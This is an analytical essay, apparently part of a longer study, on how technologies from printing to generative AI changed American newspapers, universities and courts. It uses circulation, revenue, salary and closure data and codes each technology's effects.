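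The estimates for political coverage have become smaller, and the later figure is safer to use. In the 2021 working paper, mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by around 30%. The published study of the same title (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) also reports less political news, but Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, puts the fall in mentions of congressional candidates at 12%.

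Craigslist did not measurably reduce the number of newspapers in a county by 2010, and it was too small to explain the industry's collapse. Seamans and Zhu estimated that it saved people who placed classifieds $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, a little over 1% of the roughly $376 billion newspapers earned from advertising in those years. Newspapers also lost classifieds to sites for jobs, cars and houses, and their total advertising revenue fell most steeply between 2007 and 2009, during a deep recession. The Craigslist studies are good evidence of how newspapers respond to losing part of their business, but much weaker evidence of how much the internet as a whole cost them.

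### The American newspaper since 2000

Pew's figures show the collapse of advertising, and also that readers went on paying.

| Year | Weekday circulation (millions) | Advertising income ($ billions) | Income from readers ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 63.3 | 23.5 | 7.4 |
| 2000 | 55.8 | 48.7 | 10.5 |
| 2005 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 10.7 |
| 2009 | 45.7 | 27.6 | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 20.9 | 9.8 | 11.6 |

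The dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation, so readers' payments in 2022 were worth much less than those in 2000. In 2020 newspapers earned more from readers than from advertisers for the first time in the series, which begins in 1956.

The 2022 circulation figure omits many digital subscribers because the largest papers do not fully report them to the auditors. When Pew includes the digital subscription counts that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* publish themselves, the 2022 total more than doubles to 43.0 million, and circulation rises from 2019 onward. A few national papers replaced advertising with subscriptions, but local papers mostly could not.

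Employment fell as steeply as advertising. Newspaper newsrooms employed about 71,000 people in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, according to Pew figures in InDepthNH's *Among the Latest Cost-Cutting Moves*. The Courier-Herald in Washington State reports that total newspaper employment, including printing, delivery and sales, fell from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,500 in 2024.

*Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Medill Local News Initiative at Northwestern University, reports that about 5,400 newspapers are still publishing, down 40% from nearly 9,000 in 2004. It also found 238 counties with no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. Most of the recent closures were small papers, and the immediate causes were often ordinary ones, such as a rise of nearly 18% in the price of newsprint in a year and owners retiring without finding a buyer.

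Medill's totals show a smaller rise in closures in the latest year than the sharp acceleration it describes. It counted 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026, about 14 months, or roughly 146 a year. The previous annual report had counted 136, according to Bauder (2025) in *Some 50 million Americans live in places with either one or zero news sources*. New outlets have replaced some of the losses. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) mentions 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026, though an earlier Medill summary found that the vast majority of recent startups were in metropolitan areas, which usually had some local news already.

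### Social media and borrowed readers

Social media at first appeared to help newspapers. In the early 2010s, people shared articles on Facebook, their friends clicked, and publishers gained readers they had not paid to reach. By 2015, Facebook was sending news sites more visitors than Google, according to the analytics firm Parse.ly. Editors hired social media staff, rewrote headlines to encourage sharing, and paid for video when Facebook began to promote it.

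But Facebook could change its policy without hurting itself. In 2018 it altered its feed to favour posts from friends and family. In 2023 its owner, Meta, blocked news in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. Traffic from Facebook to news sites fell by 48% that year, according to Chartbeat, another analytics firm.

Pew's figures for the websites of the 50 largest American papers show a similar rise and fall. The average site had 8.2 million monthly visitors in late 2014, 13.9 million in late 2020 and 8.8 million in late 2022. The pandemic and a presidential election contributed to the 2020 figure, so part of the drop was a return to normal. But visits also got shorter, from an average of just over two and a half minutes in 2014 to about one and a half in 2022.

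### AI summaries and news traffic

The fall in visitors between 2020 and 2022 makes it harder to measure AI's effect since then. Traffic to those 50 sites had dropped by 36% by the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI can't have caused all of the longer decline in newspapers' web traffic. Traffic to 100 of the largest papers fell by more than 45% in the four years to 2025, according to a Claremont McKenna College summary of Medill's findings, and *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (久遠, 2026) reports that the equivalent figure a year later was 50%.

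AI Overviews are the most direct way AI could be reducing news traffic. Google introduced these machine-written summaries above its search results in May 2024, and people who read them may not need to visit the sites they draw on. Pew researchers who tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without a summary, but in only 8% of searches with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary just 1% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and a short answer often satisfied people who asked questions even before AI.

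Publishers' figures vary widely. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a trade association's survey of large publishers, which found that their visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. The paper also mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising income, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Those two cases became known because they were extreme, so the median is a better guide.

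*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) separates search visits to news sites from direct visits. Both fell after May 2024. AI Overviews can directly explain only the fall in search visits, so something else was also driving readers away, perhaps chatbots or social video. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, which could have affected search traffic independently of AI Overviews.

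Google disputes that its summaries harm publishers. In a post cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), it claims that AI is "driving more queries and higher quality clicks", meaning that visitors are less likely to leave at once. It has also said that the total number of clicks it sends to websites is roughly stable, but it did not publish the data behind this claim. Even if the total is stable, news sites could be losing visitors to forums and video. Google also criticised Pew's method and choice of searches.

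Many publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in the second half of 2023. When Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-generated search summaries, publishers could not opt out in the same way, because blocking Google's search crawler would also remove their sites from ordinary results. The European Commission and Britain's competition authority have been examining the summaries.

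Licensing has replaced little of the lost income so far. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years. In 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Each deal's yearly value is 1% or less of the publisher's annual revenue. Most local papers have no comparable deal.

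Newsrooms have also adopted AI, most radically at McClatchy, which runs 29 American dailies. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that in November 2026 executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model and that the company would reorganise around AI. It has started sites on crime, college sport and outdoor life, some of which carry AI-generated articles. Visitors to McClatchy's publications had fallen by 39% in a year, and paid digital subscriptions by 17%. Two months earlier it had laid off more than 90 journalists. A person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that AI was not the reason, and McClatchy had heavy debts and a hedge fund owner that had been cutting costs since 2020. The company is an early example of a publisher using AI in response to losses that mostly have older causes.

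### Coding the five cases

The levels below are for the United States, which has the fullest records.

| Technology | First commercial use | Level after 14 years | Level today | Direction | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1845 | 3 (1859) | 3 | Strengthened | 1 year |
| Radio | 1920 | 2 (1934) | 2 | Mixed | 13 years |
| Television | 1941 | 1 (1955) | 3 | Weakened | About 35 years |
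| Internet | 1989 | 2 (2003) | 3 | Weakened | 8 years |
| Social media | 1997 | 2 (2011) | 3 | Weakened | 12 years |

The timeline for the telegraph starts in 1845, when the line between Washington and Baltimore began charging the public. The first level 2 change was the cost-sharing agreement of 1846. The telegraph seems to have eventually reached level 3, because daily news from distant places became one of the main things newspapers sold. A stricter coder would keep it at level 2 throughout, on the grounds that newspapers had always printed news from Washington and now printed it sooner.

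For radio, the first level 2 change is the AP's 1933 ban. Measuring instead to the AP's earlier restrictions on members' broadcasts, from the 1920s, would shorten the lag by several years.

Television is the hardest case to put a date on. The 35-year lag ends in the late 1970s, when evening papers began closing or switching to morning publication in large numbers. If Angelucci and colleagues are right that papers cut local political coverage soon after television arrived, the lag could be closer to ten years and the level for 1955 could be 2. The level today could also be 2, since most dailies survived and advertising kept growing. It is 3 here because television replaced newspapers as the main source of news for most Americans.

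The internet's lag ends in 1997, when the *Dallas Morning News* broke with the practice of printing first and published a major story on its website before it ran in the paper. The internet's level after 14 years is the most instructive figure in the table. In 2003 newspapers earned $46.2 billion from advertising, within 7% of the record they would set two years later. By 2009 that revenue had fallen by two-fifths, so anyone who judged the internet's effect in 2003 would have wrongly concluded that the press was absorbing it.

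The internet is now close to level 4, which requires most organisations of a kind to close or lose their role. Forty per cent of newspapers have closed, and at the latest rate of closure the share would pass half in about six years.

Social media is hard to score because the same loss can be counted twice. Facebook took display advertising that newspapers might otherwise have lost to other websites, so a coder who attributes all of that lost revenue to the internet could reasonably give social media a 2. Its power over which stories people see is a better argument for a 3 than the lost advertising. The lag ends in 2009, when several large papers wrote rules for their reporters' use of social media.

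Coding another country could change the results considerably. The daily circulation of Indian newspapers grew from about 39 million copies in 2006 to 63 million in 2016, while American papers lost readers every year.

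## What happened to universities

Newspapers suffered when other companies offered the most profitable part of their package for less. Universities also sell a package. They teach, store knowledge, do research, award degrees and bring young people together, and students usually pay one fee for all of it.

| Function | Technologies that could do part of it | What stayed with universities |
|---|---|---|
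| Teaching | Printing, radio, television, the internet, AI | Deadlines, feedback and practical training |
| Storing knowledge | Printing, the internet | Rare and specialised collections |
| Research | AI | Laboratories and the training of researchers |
| Awarding degrees | None so far | Recognition by governments and employers |
| Bringing young people together | Social media, in part | Living and studying in one place |

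The degree has been the hardest part of a university to copy. Anyone can explain calculus in a book or a video, but a certificate is worth little unless employers, licensing boards and other universities accept it. Americans who finish a degree earn noticeably more than those who leave a few courses short, although both groups took nearly the same classes. Part of that gap exists because people who finish differ in other ways from people who drop out.

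### Professors' pay after printing

Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, found that cheap printed books made professors more valuable, even though students could now read for themselves what a lecturer used to read aloud. He collected 8,357 yearly salaries from seven Italian universities for the years 1400 to 1599 and compared 7,015 of them with what skilled building workers earned in the same years.

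| Period | Median professor's salary, in years of a skilled worker's wages | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1424 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 1450–1474 | 0.94 | 1.93 |
| 1475–1499 | 1.36 | 2.87 |
| 1500–1524 | 1.74 | 3.46 |
| 1525–1549 | 2.07 | 3.66 |
| 1575–1599 | 2.29 | 3.42 |

The median professor's salary rose from about the same as a skilled worker's wage to twice that wage, but this took until the second quarter of the sixteenth century. Rome had its first press in 1467, so most professors teaching then never saw their pay double. Lower-paid professors also gained, with salaries at the 25th percentile rising from about half a skilled worker's wage to 1.3 times that wage.

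Professors of science, including medicine, gained the most. Their mean salary rose from 2.1 to 3.9 times a skilled worker's wage, while the mean for other professors, such as lawyers and classicists, rose from 1.8 to 2.9 times. In records of 29,016 lecture courses, the share on scientific subjects was falling before printing and grew afterwards.

Dittmar's explanation begins with weak authors' rights, which let printers in other cities copy successful books freely, so few scholars could live on what they wrote. But books spread a professor's name across Europe, and a famous professor attracted students, who rented rooms and spent money in the town. The Venetian senate had warned in 1413 that "students follow famous teachers" and that its university would be ruined without them. Universities and princes therefore bid against each other for well-known scholars. Galileo rushed his telescope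 discoveries into print for the Frankfurt book fair of 1610, and left his chair at Padua for the Medici court that year.

Books also made professors better at their jobs, because a scholar could now compare several authorities at one desk. Economists would call books and professors complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. Readers could check one author's anatomy or astronomy against another's, which made it easier to tell who was good at science and worth hiring.

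The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Printers reached the Italian university cities within a few years of one another, so Dittmar can't compare professors who had a press nearby with professors who did not. He relies on timing instead. The median salary had been flat for 75 years and began to rise before the Reformation and Columbus's voyage. But Italy also entered decades of war in 1494, which may have raised the demand for mathematicians who understood artillery and fortifications.

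Professors' relative pay can also change for reasons unrelated to books. A full professor in the United States earned 4.2 times as much as a manufacturing worker in 1908 but 2.1 times as much in 1960, when pay across the country had become more equal. The Italian figures are strong evidence that printing did not make professors redundant, but weaker evidence that it caused their pay to double.

### Decline in the 1600s and reform around 1800

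Higher pay for professors did not protect universities for long. In *The Universities of the Renaissance and Reformation*, Grendler (2004) counts 29 working universities in Europe in 1400 and 73 in 1625, yet he finds them in decline everywhere by the early seventeenth century. War and plague hurt many of them, students brawled, and professors clung to Aristotle. None of these problems was new, and Grendler thinks competition from other schools was the deciding factor.

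The Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, had 245 schools for students from outside the order in 1599 and 578 in 1679. Many of these schools added philosophy, mathematics and theology to their Latin courses, and so took over part of the university curriculum. Their boarding schools for noblemen also taught riding, dancing and French, and parents thought them safer than universities, where students carried swords. Protestant cities opened small academies, the most important of them in Geneva.

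These rivals mostly took students without awarding degrees. Young nobles didn't need a degree to get ahead, so the universities' legal monopoly on degrees did nothing to keep them. In 1584 the College of Physicians in Milan let candidates count three years at the local Jesuit school towards the seven years of study for a medical doctorate. A monopoly on degrees protects a university only while students need the degree and the professions refuse to recognise teaching done elsewhere.

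Grendler does not list printing among the causes of decline, although cheap textbooks presumably helped new schools get started. Competition did not always harm universities. Zanardello's *Early Modern Academies, Universities and Growth* finds that scientific academies, where scholars met to share their research, improved the quality of existing universities.

German universities reached their low point around 1800. According to Collier's *The Origin of the Research University*, they had 4,400 students in 1720 but fewer than 3,000 by 1800, although the German population had doubled. Some reformers wanted to replace them with vocational colleges, as France did with its own. After Napoleon's armies arrived, half of Germany's universities closed within a few years.

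*The Research University, Invention, and Industry* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2022) attributes the changes that followed to these political shocks. Prussia lost its main university, at Halle, and founded one in Berlin to replace it. Reformers there and elsewhere gave more weight to science and expected professors to do research as well as teach. Which universities closed depended largely on where the armies went. Before the French Revolution, enrolment had grown at least as fast at the universities that later closed as at those that survived.

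War and politics brought universities closer to level 4 on the depth scale than any information technology has. Printing did contribute to the reform, but very slowly. In the 1730s the new university at Göttingen began expecting its professors to publish, because well-known authors attracted rich students. In 1749, about 300 years after Gutenberg, Prussia made publication a condition of becoming a professor. Collier argues that rewarding people for what they wrote prepared universities to reward research.

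### Radio and television courses

American colleges took up radio eagerly. In 1925 the State University of Iowa offered courses for credit by radio, and 64 of the first 80 students completed them. But the historian S. E. Frost found that educational institutions obtained 202 broadcasting licences between 1921 and 1936 and still held only 38 of them at the end of that period. Federal regulators demanded expensive equipment and often gave colleges the worst hours, commercial stations wanted their frequencies, and the Depression cut their budgets. By 1940 radio courses for credit had almost disappeared.

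Television attracted far larger audiences but not many more students. In 1957 New York University and CBS launched *Sunrise Semester*, a series of early-morning lectures that began with comparative literature. About 120,000 people watched the first course, and bookshops sold out of Stendhal's *The Red and the Black*. Only 177 viewers, about one in 700, paid $75 to take it for credit. The programme did not threaten to replace the campus, but it stayed on the air until 1982 because it was cheap to make and gave CBS some educational programming.

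Viewers of broadcast courses had to be free at a fixed hour, couldn't ask questions and had nobody expecting them to turn up. Anyone who wanted credit still had to enrol at a college and sit its examinations. Universities had also been teaching by post since the nineteenth century, so broadcasting gave them another way to teach at a distance.

Britain's Open University avoided most of these problems. It received its royal charter in 1969, admitted about 24,000 students in 1971 and required no previous qualifications. Students watched lectures on the BBC, but spent much more of their time on specially written textbooks and assignments that tutors marked and returned. Many also attended a summer school. Above all, the university could award its own degrees and received public money to teach. It kept growing after the BBC stopped broadcasting its course programmes in 2006, which suggests that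 television was never essential.

An American project similar to the Open University did much worse. The University of Mid-America, a partnership of Midwestern state universities, produced television courses from 1974 but could not award degrees. It closed in 1982 after federal funding ended. This comparison doesn't prove that degree-granting powers made the difference, because it covers only two projects and the Open University also had far more public support.

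### Online courses and accreditation

In 2011 about 160,000 people signed up for a free Stanford course on artificial intelligence, and more than 20,000 finished it. Investors and universities quickly founded companies to offer massive open online courses, or MOOCs, which anyone could join at little or no cost. The economist Eli Noam had predicted in 1995 that electronic teaching would undermine the university, and many people thought his prediction was coming true.

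Many people enrolled, but few completed the courses. Harvard and MIT's first 17 open courses drew 841,687 registrations and led to 43,196 certificates, about 5%. More than a third of registrants never opened the course material. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente later examined six years of the two universities' courses and found that completion had fallen to about 3% by 2017–18. Among people who had paid for a certificate, 46% finished.

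The low overall figure is a partly unfair measure of MOOCs, because signing up was free and many people only wanted to look around. The students' backgrounds are better evidence that MOOCs did not replace universities. In a 2013 University of Pennsylvania survey of people taking its open courses, more than 80% already had a degree. That year San José State University tried giving credit for courses from Udacity, a MOOC company, but suspended the scheme after each of the first three courses had a pass rate of about 50% or lower.

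Online degrees grew much more than free courses did. The share of American students studying entirely online rose from about one in eight in 2012 to about one in four in 2022. Southern New Hampshire University had roughly 2,500 students in 2003, mostly on its campus, and now teaches well over 150,000 online.

Accreditation explains much of the difference. Accreditors are outside bodies that check whether a college meets certain standards, and in the United States only students at accredited colleges can use federal grants and loans. A new company can put lectures online in a week, but it needs years to gain accreditation, and until then its students have to pay the whole fee themselves. From 1992, even an accredited college generally lost federal aid if it taught more than half its courses at a distance. Congress lifted that limit for online teaching in 2006, and universities that were already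 accredited were best placed to benefit.

In 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology launched its own master's degree in computer science as a MOOC with Udacity. The degree cost about $7,000, a small fraction of the price on campus, and enrolment eventually passed 10,000. Goodman, Melkers and Pallais compared applicants whose undergraduate grades fell just above and just below an admissions cut-off. Those just above it were much more likely to get in and enrol, while few of those just below it enrolled anywhere else. The degree mainly reached people who would otherwise not have studied at all, so it took few students from other universities.

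Employers don't treat all accredited degrees alike. Deming and colleagues sent thousands of fictitious job applications and found that those listing a business degree from a large online for-profit college received 22% fewer replies than those listing one from an unselective public university. Employers may have doubted the teaching, the students or both.

The pandemic tested whether students would accept online teaching in place of a campus. In autumn 2020 nearly half of American students took all their courses remotely. By 2022 the proportion had fallen to about a quarter, which was still well above the level before the pandemic. Students online had the same professors and were working towards the same degrees, so many of them evidently wanted the other things a campus offers.

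Social media has affected conduct at universities more than teaching. Facebook opened in 2004 to Harvard students only and spread through other universities first. It added to campus life rather than replacing it. Universities later had to decide what their staff could post. In 2013, after a professor's tweet about the gun lobby caused an outcry, the Kansas Board of Regents made "improper use of social media" a possible ground for dismissal. Such rules affect academic freedom but have not changed courses or degrees.

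### AI and the value of a degree

AI threatens the degree more directly than a recorded lecture does, because it can do the work that universities use to judge students. In a survey of 1,041 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, published in 2025, 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Much of that use was legitimate, such as asking for an explanation, but 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. British universities proved about five cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, according to figures the *Guardian* collected, so they probably caught only a small share of the cheating.

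Many universities have responded by returning to older methods. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen by 80% in two years at Berkeley's campus shop. The University of Sydney now separates supervised assessments, where it can control the use of AI, from open ones, where it generally allows it. These changes of procedure, level 2 on the depth scale, came within three years of ChatGPT's release. They cost money because somebody has to supervise exams or question each student in person.

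AI can help or harm learning, depending on how students use it. Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided most of that loss. In a study of 194 Harvard physics students, Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, in less time.

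Both experiments were published in 2025 but used models from 2023, and newer models can explain more and make fewer mistakes. A better model doesn't remove the problem in the Turkish study, though, because pupils had skipped the effort of working out the answer. The Harvard experiment covered only two lessons and students who were used to studying hard, so it doesn't show whether people would work through a whole degree with an AI tutor and no college, which is where MOOCs failed.

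AI has not yet caused a general fall in enrolment. In January 2026 the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from American colleges, reported that total enrolment had risen by about 1% in autumn 2025. But enrolment in computer science fell after years of growth. Some applicants may have decided that AI would do the work of junior programmers, although technology companies had also been cutting jobs for other reasons.

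A bigger threat would be a fall in the graduate wage premium, the extra pay that graduates receive. In 2025 Abel and Deitz of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put median pay at about $80,000 for American graduates and $47,000 for people with only a high school diploma, a premium of about 70%. Those figures cover workers of all ages, most of whom started their careers long before ChatGPT, so a sudden fall in the value of a new degree would barely change them.

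Employment among younger workers is an earlier warning sign. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records in a 2025 study and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. But the job market for new graduates had begun to weaken before ChatGPT was released. AI would also reduce the graduate premium only if it hurt graduates more than other workers, and school-leavers looking for office work face competition from the same software.

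### How fast American colleges are closing

About 0.5% of the country's roughly 1,700 private nonprofit colleges announced in 2025 that they would close. *The Colleges That Couldn’t Survive 2025* (Moody, 2025) counted at least 15 closure announcements that year, and an updated version of the article (Times Higher Education, 2025) gives 16. Seven were campuses of Pennsylvania State University, a public institution, which leaves eight or nine private colleges. *Experts say higher education is an industry in turmoil* (Marcus, 2026) reports that colleges are closing at a rate of about one every three weeks, or about 17 a year. That would be 1% of private nonprofit colleges if all the closures were private, but the usual count includes public ones.

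*9 Colleges Closing In 2026* (Farrington, 2026) lists nine private colleges that had closed or were due to close during the year, again about 0.5%. Marcus reports a higher rate over a longer period, with nearly 150 private nonprofit closures in ten years, or just under 1% a year. Newspapers are closing faster, at 2.5% to 3% a year. At the rates for colleges, half would be gone in roughly 75 to 140 years, far longer than the 10 to 15 years Clayton Christensen once suggested.

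Closures may speed up. The Hechinger Report's *More than a quarter of private colleges are at risk of closing* (2026) describes a projection by the consulting firm Huron that 442 private colleges are at risk of closing or merging within ten years. If all did, about 3% of private colleges would close or merge each year. However, Huron sells advice to struggling colleges, and colleges at risk may not close. The 442 colleges are also small, with about 1,500 students each on average. Together they have 670,000 students, less than 4% of American college students.

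Falling births will explain more of the coming decline in college enrolment than of the past one. American births peaked in 2007 at 4.3 million and have since fallen to about 3.6 million a year. Children born in 2007 reached 18 in 2025, so the number of school-leavers nationally is only now starting to shrink. Enrolment had already peaked in 2011 and is still about two million below that level. Much of that fall came at community colleges, as adults found jobs after the recession, and at for-profit colleges. *Tracking College Closures and Mergers* (Castillo and Welding, 2025) reports that for-profit colleges had the highest closure rates from 2012 to 2019.

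Outcomes differ by region because the number of school-leavers in much of the Northeast and Midwest began falling well before 2025. Eight of the nine colleges on Farrington's list are in those regions. Nearly all had lost between 30% and 70% of their students over a decade, and they depended on tuition fees. The ninth, Providence Christian College in California, had an endowment of $25,322 when it lost a federal grant worth about $600,000 a year.

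Technology probably made these losses worse. A small college that runs short of local 18-year-olds might once have recruited working adults, but it now competes for them with huge online universities. Nobody has measured how many closures this competition accounts for. AI can't explain enrolment declines that began years before ChatGPT, and the reasons colleges give are more ordinary. The University of Providence in Montana, which will close in 2027, cited "years of sustained enrollment decline and increasing financial pressure" (Spitalniak, 2026, *University of Providence to shutter in summer 2027*). It was also losing about $8 million a year in support from a hospital group.

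### Coding the six cases

The levels for printing describe Italy, and the others describe the United States.

| Technology | First commercial use | Level after 14 years | Level today | Direction | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | About 1450 | 0 (1464) | 2 | Strengthened | 25 to 50 years |
| Telegraph | 1845 | 0 (1859) | 0 | None | No level 2 change |
| Radio | 1920 | 1 (1934) | 1 | Mixed | No level 2 change |
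| Television | 1941 | 1 (1955) | 1 | Strengthened | No level 2 change |
| Internet | 1989 | 2 (2003) | 2 | Mixed | 10 years |
| Social media | 1997 | 1 (2011) | 2 | Mixed | 16 years |

Printing's lag ends in the last quarter of the fifteenth century, when Italian universities began to move their teaching towards science. Its level today is 2 because research became a main function of universities more than three centuries later, after a political upheaval. The level could be 3 if printing deserves most of the credit for that change.

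Radio and television stay at level 1 because colleges already gave credit for courses by post. In Britain, television would score at least 2, since the government created a new kind of university around it.

The internet's lag ends in 1999, when an accreditor first approved a fully online American university, Jones International University, which announced its closure in 2015. The internet's level today is the most debatable in the table. Existing universities still do most of the teaching and award nearly all the degrees, and online courses changed how most of them taught more than what they sold. Even so, a coder could give the internet a 3, because online tuition has become a main source of income for some universities.

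The lag for social media ends with the Kansas rule of 2013. If a less prominent university adopted a rule earlier, the lag would be shorter, but the level after 14 years would change only if that rule dated from 2011 or before.

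## What happened to courts

Universities survived cheaper rivals partly because employers and governments trust their degrees. Courts have stronger protection, because only they can issue a judgment that the state will enforce. Websites can help people settle disputes, and eBay's system has handled tens of millions a year. But if the loser refuses to pay, only a court can order a bank to hand over the money. Private arbitrators also depend on courts to enforce their awards.

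Courts also set rules about which technologies they allow. A judge can order a camera out of the room, refuse a video as evidence or tell jurors to stay off Facebook, whereas newspapers couldn't stop their readers from using Craigslist. Courts have less control over technology that people use before they reach the courthouse, for example to write a lawsuit.

### Printed law and the growth of precedent

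English lawyers cited earlier cases long before printing. Manuscript notes of courtroom arguments, known as the Year Books, survive from the late thirteenth century, but copies differed and few lawyers owned many of them. Printers in London began selling statutes and Year Books in the 1480s. Edmund Plowden published a volume of carefully checked case reports in 1571, and Edward Coke published eleven more volumes, starting in 1600. With printed reports, lawyers could refer a judge to a particular page.

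The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print made texts stable. Scribes introduced new errors with every copy. A printer made hundreds of nearly identical copies, so readers in different cities could find the same mistake and a printer could correct it in the next edition. In one of her examples, people in 1237 were unsure which version of Magna Carta was in force, but by 1533 a reader could look up its history in a printed collection of statutes.

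Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early print was unreliable. Printers pirated each other's books and corrected pages partway through a print run, so copies of the same edition differed. In his view, readers came to trust books because printers and booksellers slowly built a reputation for accuracy, not because printing itself ensured it. Eisenstein replied that print should be compared with manuscripts, which were even less reliable.

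Law reports support Johns on the timing. Publishers printed many seventeenth-century reports from dead lawyers' private notes, and in 1704 Chief Justice Holt complained that they would make judges look like "a parcel of blockheads". But judges could identify a bad volume and refuse to hear it cited, the kind of correction Eisenstein described. Strict precedent came much later. English lawyers set up a council to publish reliable reports in 1865, and the House of Lords declared itself bound by its own past decisions in 1898. Printing made strict precedent practical, but courts also needed a clear hierarchy.

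### The telegraph in contract and evidence

Judges applied old rules to the new legal questions the telegraph raised. English courts had held since 1818 that a contract made by post was formed when the buyer posted the acceptance. In 1867 New York's highest court applied the same rule to telegrams, so an acceptance took effect when it was handed to the operator. Two years later a New Hampshire judge held that a telegram could count as signed writing, reasoning that it made no difference whether the operator wrote with a steel pen or a thousand miles of copper wire.

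The telegraph raised new legal questions, but the two decisions described here did not change how trials worked. Evidence law required the original of a document, and the original of a telegram could be either the message handed in or the message delivered. A Vermont court ruled in 1856 that the answer depended on which party had chosen to use the telegraph. In 1887 a wool dealer lost about $20,000 after Western Union delivered "buy" instead of "bay", a code word meaning he had already bought. The Supreme Court let him recover $1.15, the price of the message.

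### Cameras in court

In January 1935 Bruno Hauptmann went on trial in Flemington, New Jersey, for murdering the infant son of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Hundreds of reporters and more than a hundred photographers filled the small town. Radio commentators argued over the evidence every night, and newsreel companies filmed testimony even though the judge had allowed pictures only when court was not in session.

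The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, responded in 1937 with Canon 35, an ethical rule that judges should keep photographers and broadcasters out of court. The canon had no legal force, but every state except Texas and Colorado gradually adopted the ban, according to *Cameras in Court*. In 1946 the federal courts adopted a ban for criminal cases in Rule 53, according to U.S. Courts' *History of Cameras, Broadcasting, and Remote Public Access in Courts*. Rule 53 originally mentioned photographs and radio. In 1952 the ABA added television to its canon.

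The two holdout states, Texas and Colorado, tested televising trials. A station in Waco, Texas, showed a murder trial live in December 1955. Two months later, after hearings on the ban, Colorado's supreme court left the decision to each trial judge.

At the Estes hearing in 1962, at least twelve camera operators worked in the courtroom, cables ran across the floor and microphones pointed at the jury box. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority objected to televised criminal trials in general, but the fifth, John Harlan, limited his vote to notorious cases, which left the states some room to experiment.

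In 1977 Florida allowed television in its courtrooms, limited to one camera with one operator, no extra lighting and no pictures of the jury. Chandler v. Florida concerned two Miami Beach policemen convicted of burgling a restaurant. Local television had shown less than three minutes of their trial, all from the prosecution's side. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1981 because the men could not show that the camera had made their trial unfair. By 2008 all 50 states allowed cameras in some form, though some only in appeal courts (The News Media & The Law, 2008).

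Federal judges instead extended their ban on cameras to civil cases in 1972, according to the Federal Judicial Center. They have since relaxed it slightly. Since September 2023, judges may let the public listen remotely to parts of some proceedings, though U.S. Courts generally offers no remote access to criminal ones. In 2024 a committee voted almost unanimously to keep Rule 53, which bans cameras in criminal trials (Bloomberg Law, *Judiciary Rejects Media Bid to Allow Cameras in Criminal Trials*, 2024). Since 1937, members of Congress have proposed allowing cameras in federal courts (Congressional Research Service, *Video Broadcasting from the Federal Courts*, 2019). When two such bills advanced in 2026, the judiciary opposed them and cited the new danger of AI fakes (Law360, *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*).

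This history allows several response lags for television, depending on which event counts as the first change of procedure or rules.

| First change | Year | Lag from 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| The ABA adds television to its canon | 1952 | 11 years |
| Colorado lets trial judges admit cameras | 1956 | 15 years |
| Estes v. Texas | 1965 | 24 years |
| Chandler v. Florida | 1981 | 40 years |

Colorado's decision is the best endpoint for the lag because it bound a court system and dealt with television directly. One state is enough, just as one board's rule was enough for social media and universities. A ban counts as a change of rules, so the lag need not run until courts accepted cameras in 1981. Canon 35 can't count because the ABA wrote it four years before commercial television. The 1952 amendment doesn't count either, because it came from a lawyers' association rather than a court. Using the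 Supreme Court's decision instead would make the lag more than 50% longer.

### Electronic filing, online tribunals and remote hearings

A federal court in Ohio began testing electronic filing in 1996 because thousands of asbestos cases were producing more paper than it could handle. Since 2018, national rules have required lawyers to file electronically in federal court. People without lawyers can usually do so only if a local rule or a judge allows it. Federal committees were still working on electronic filing for people without lawyers in December 2025, according to the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025).

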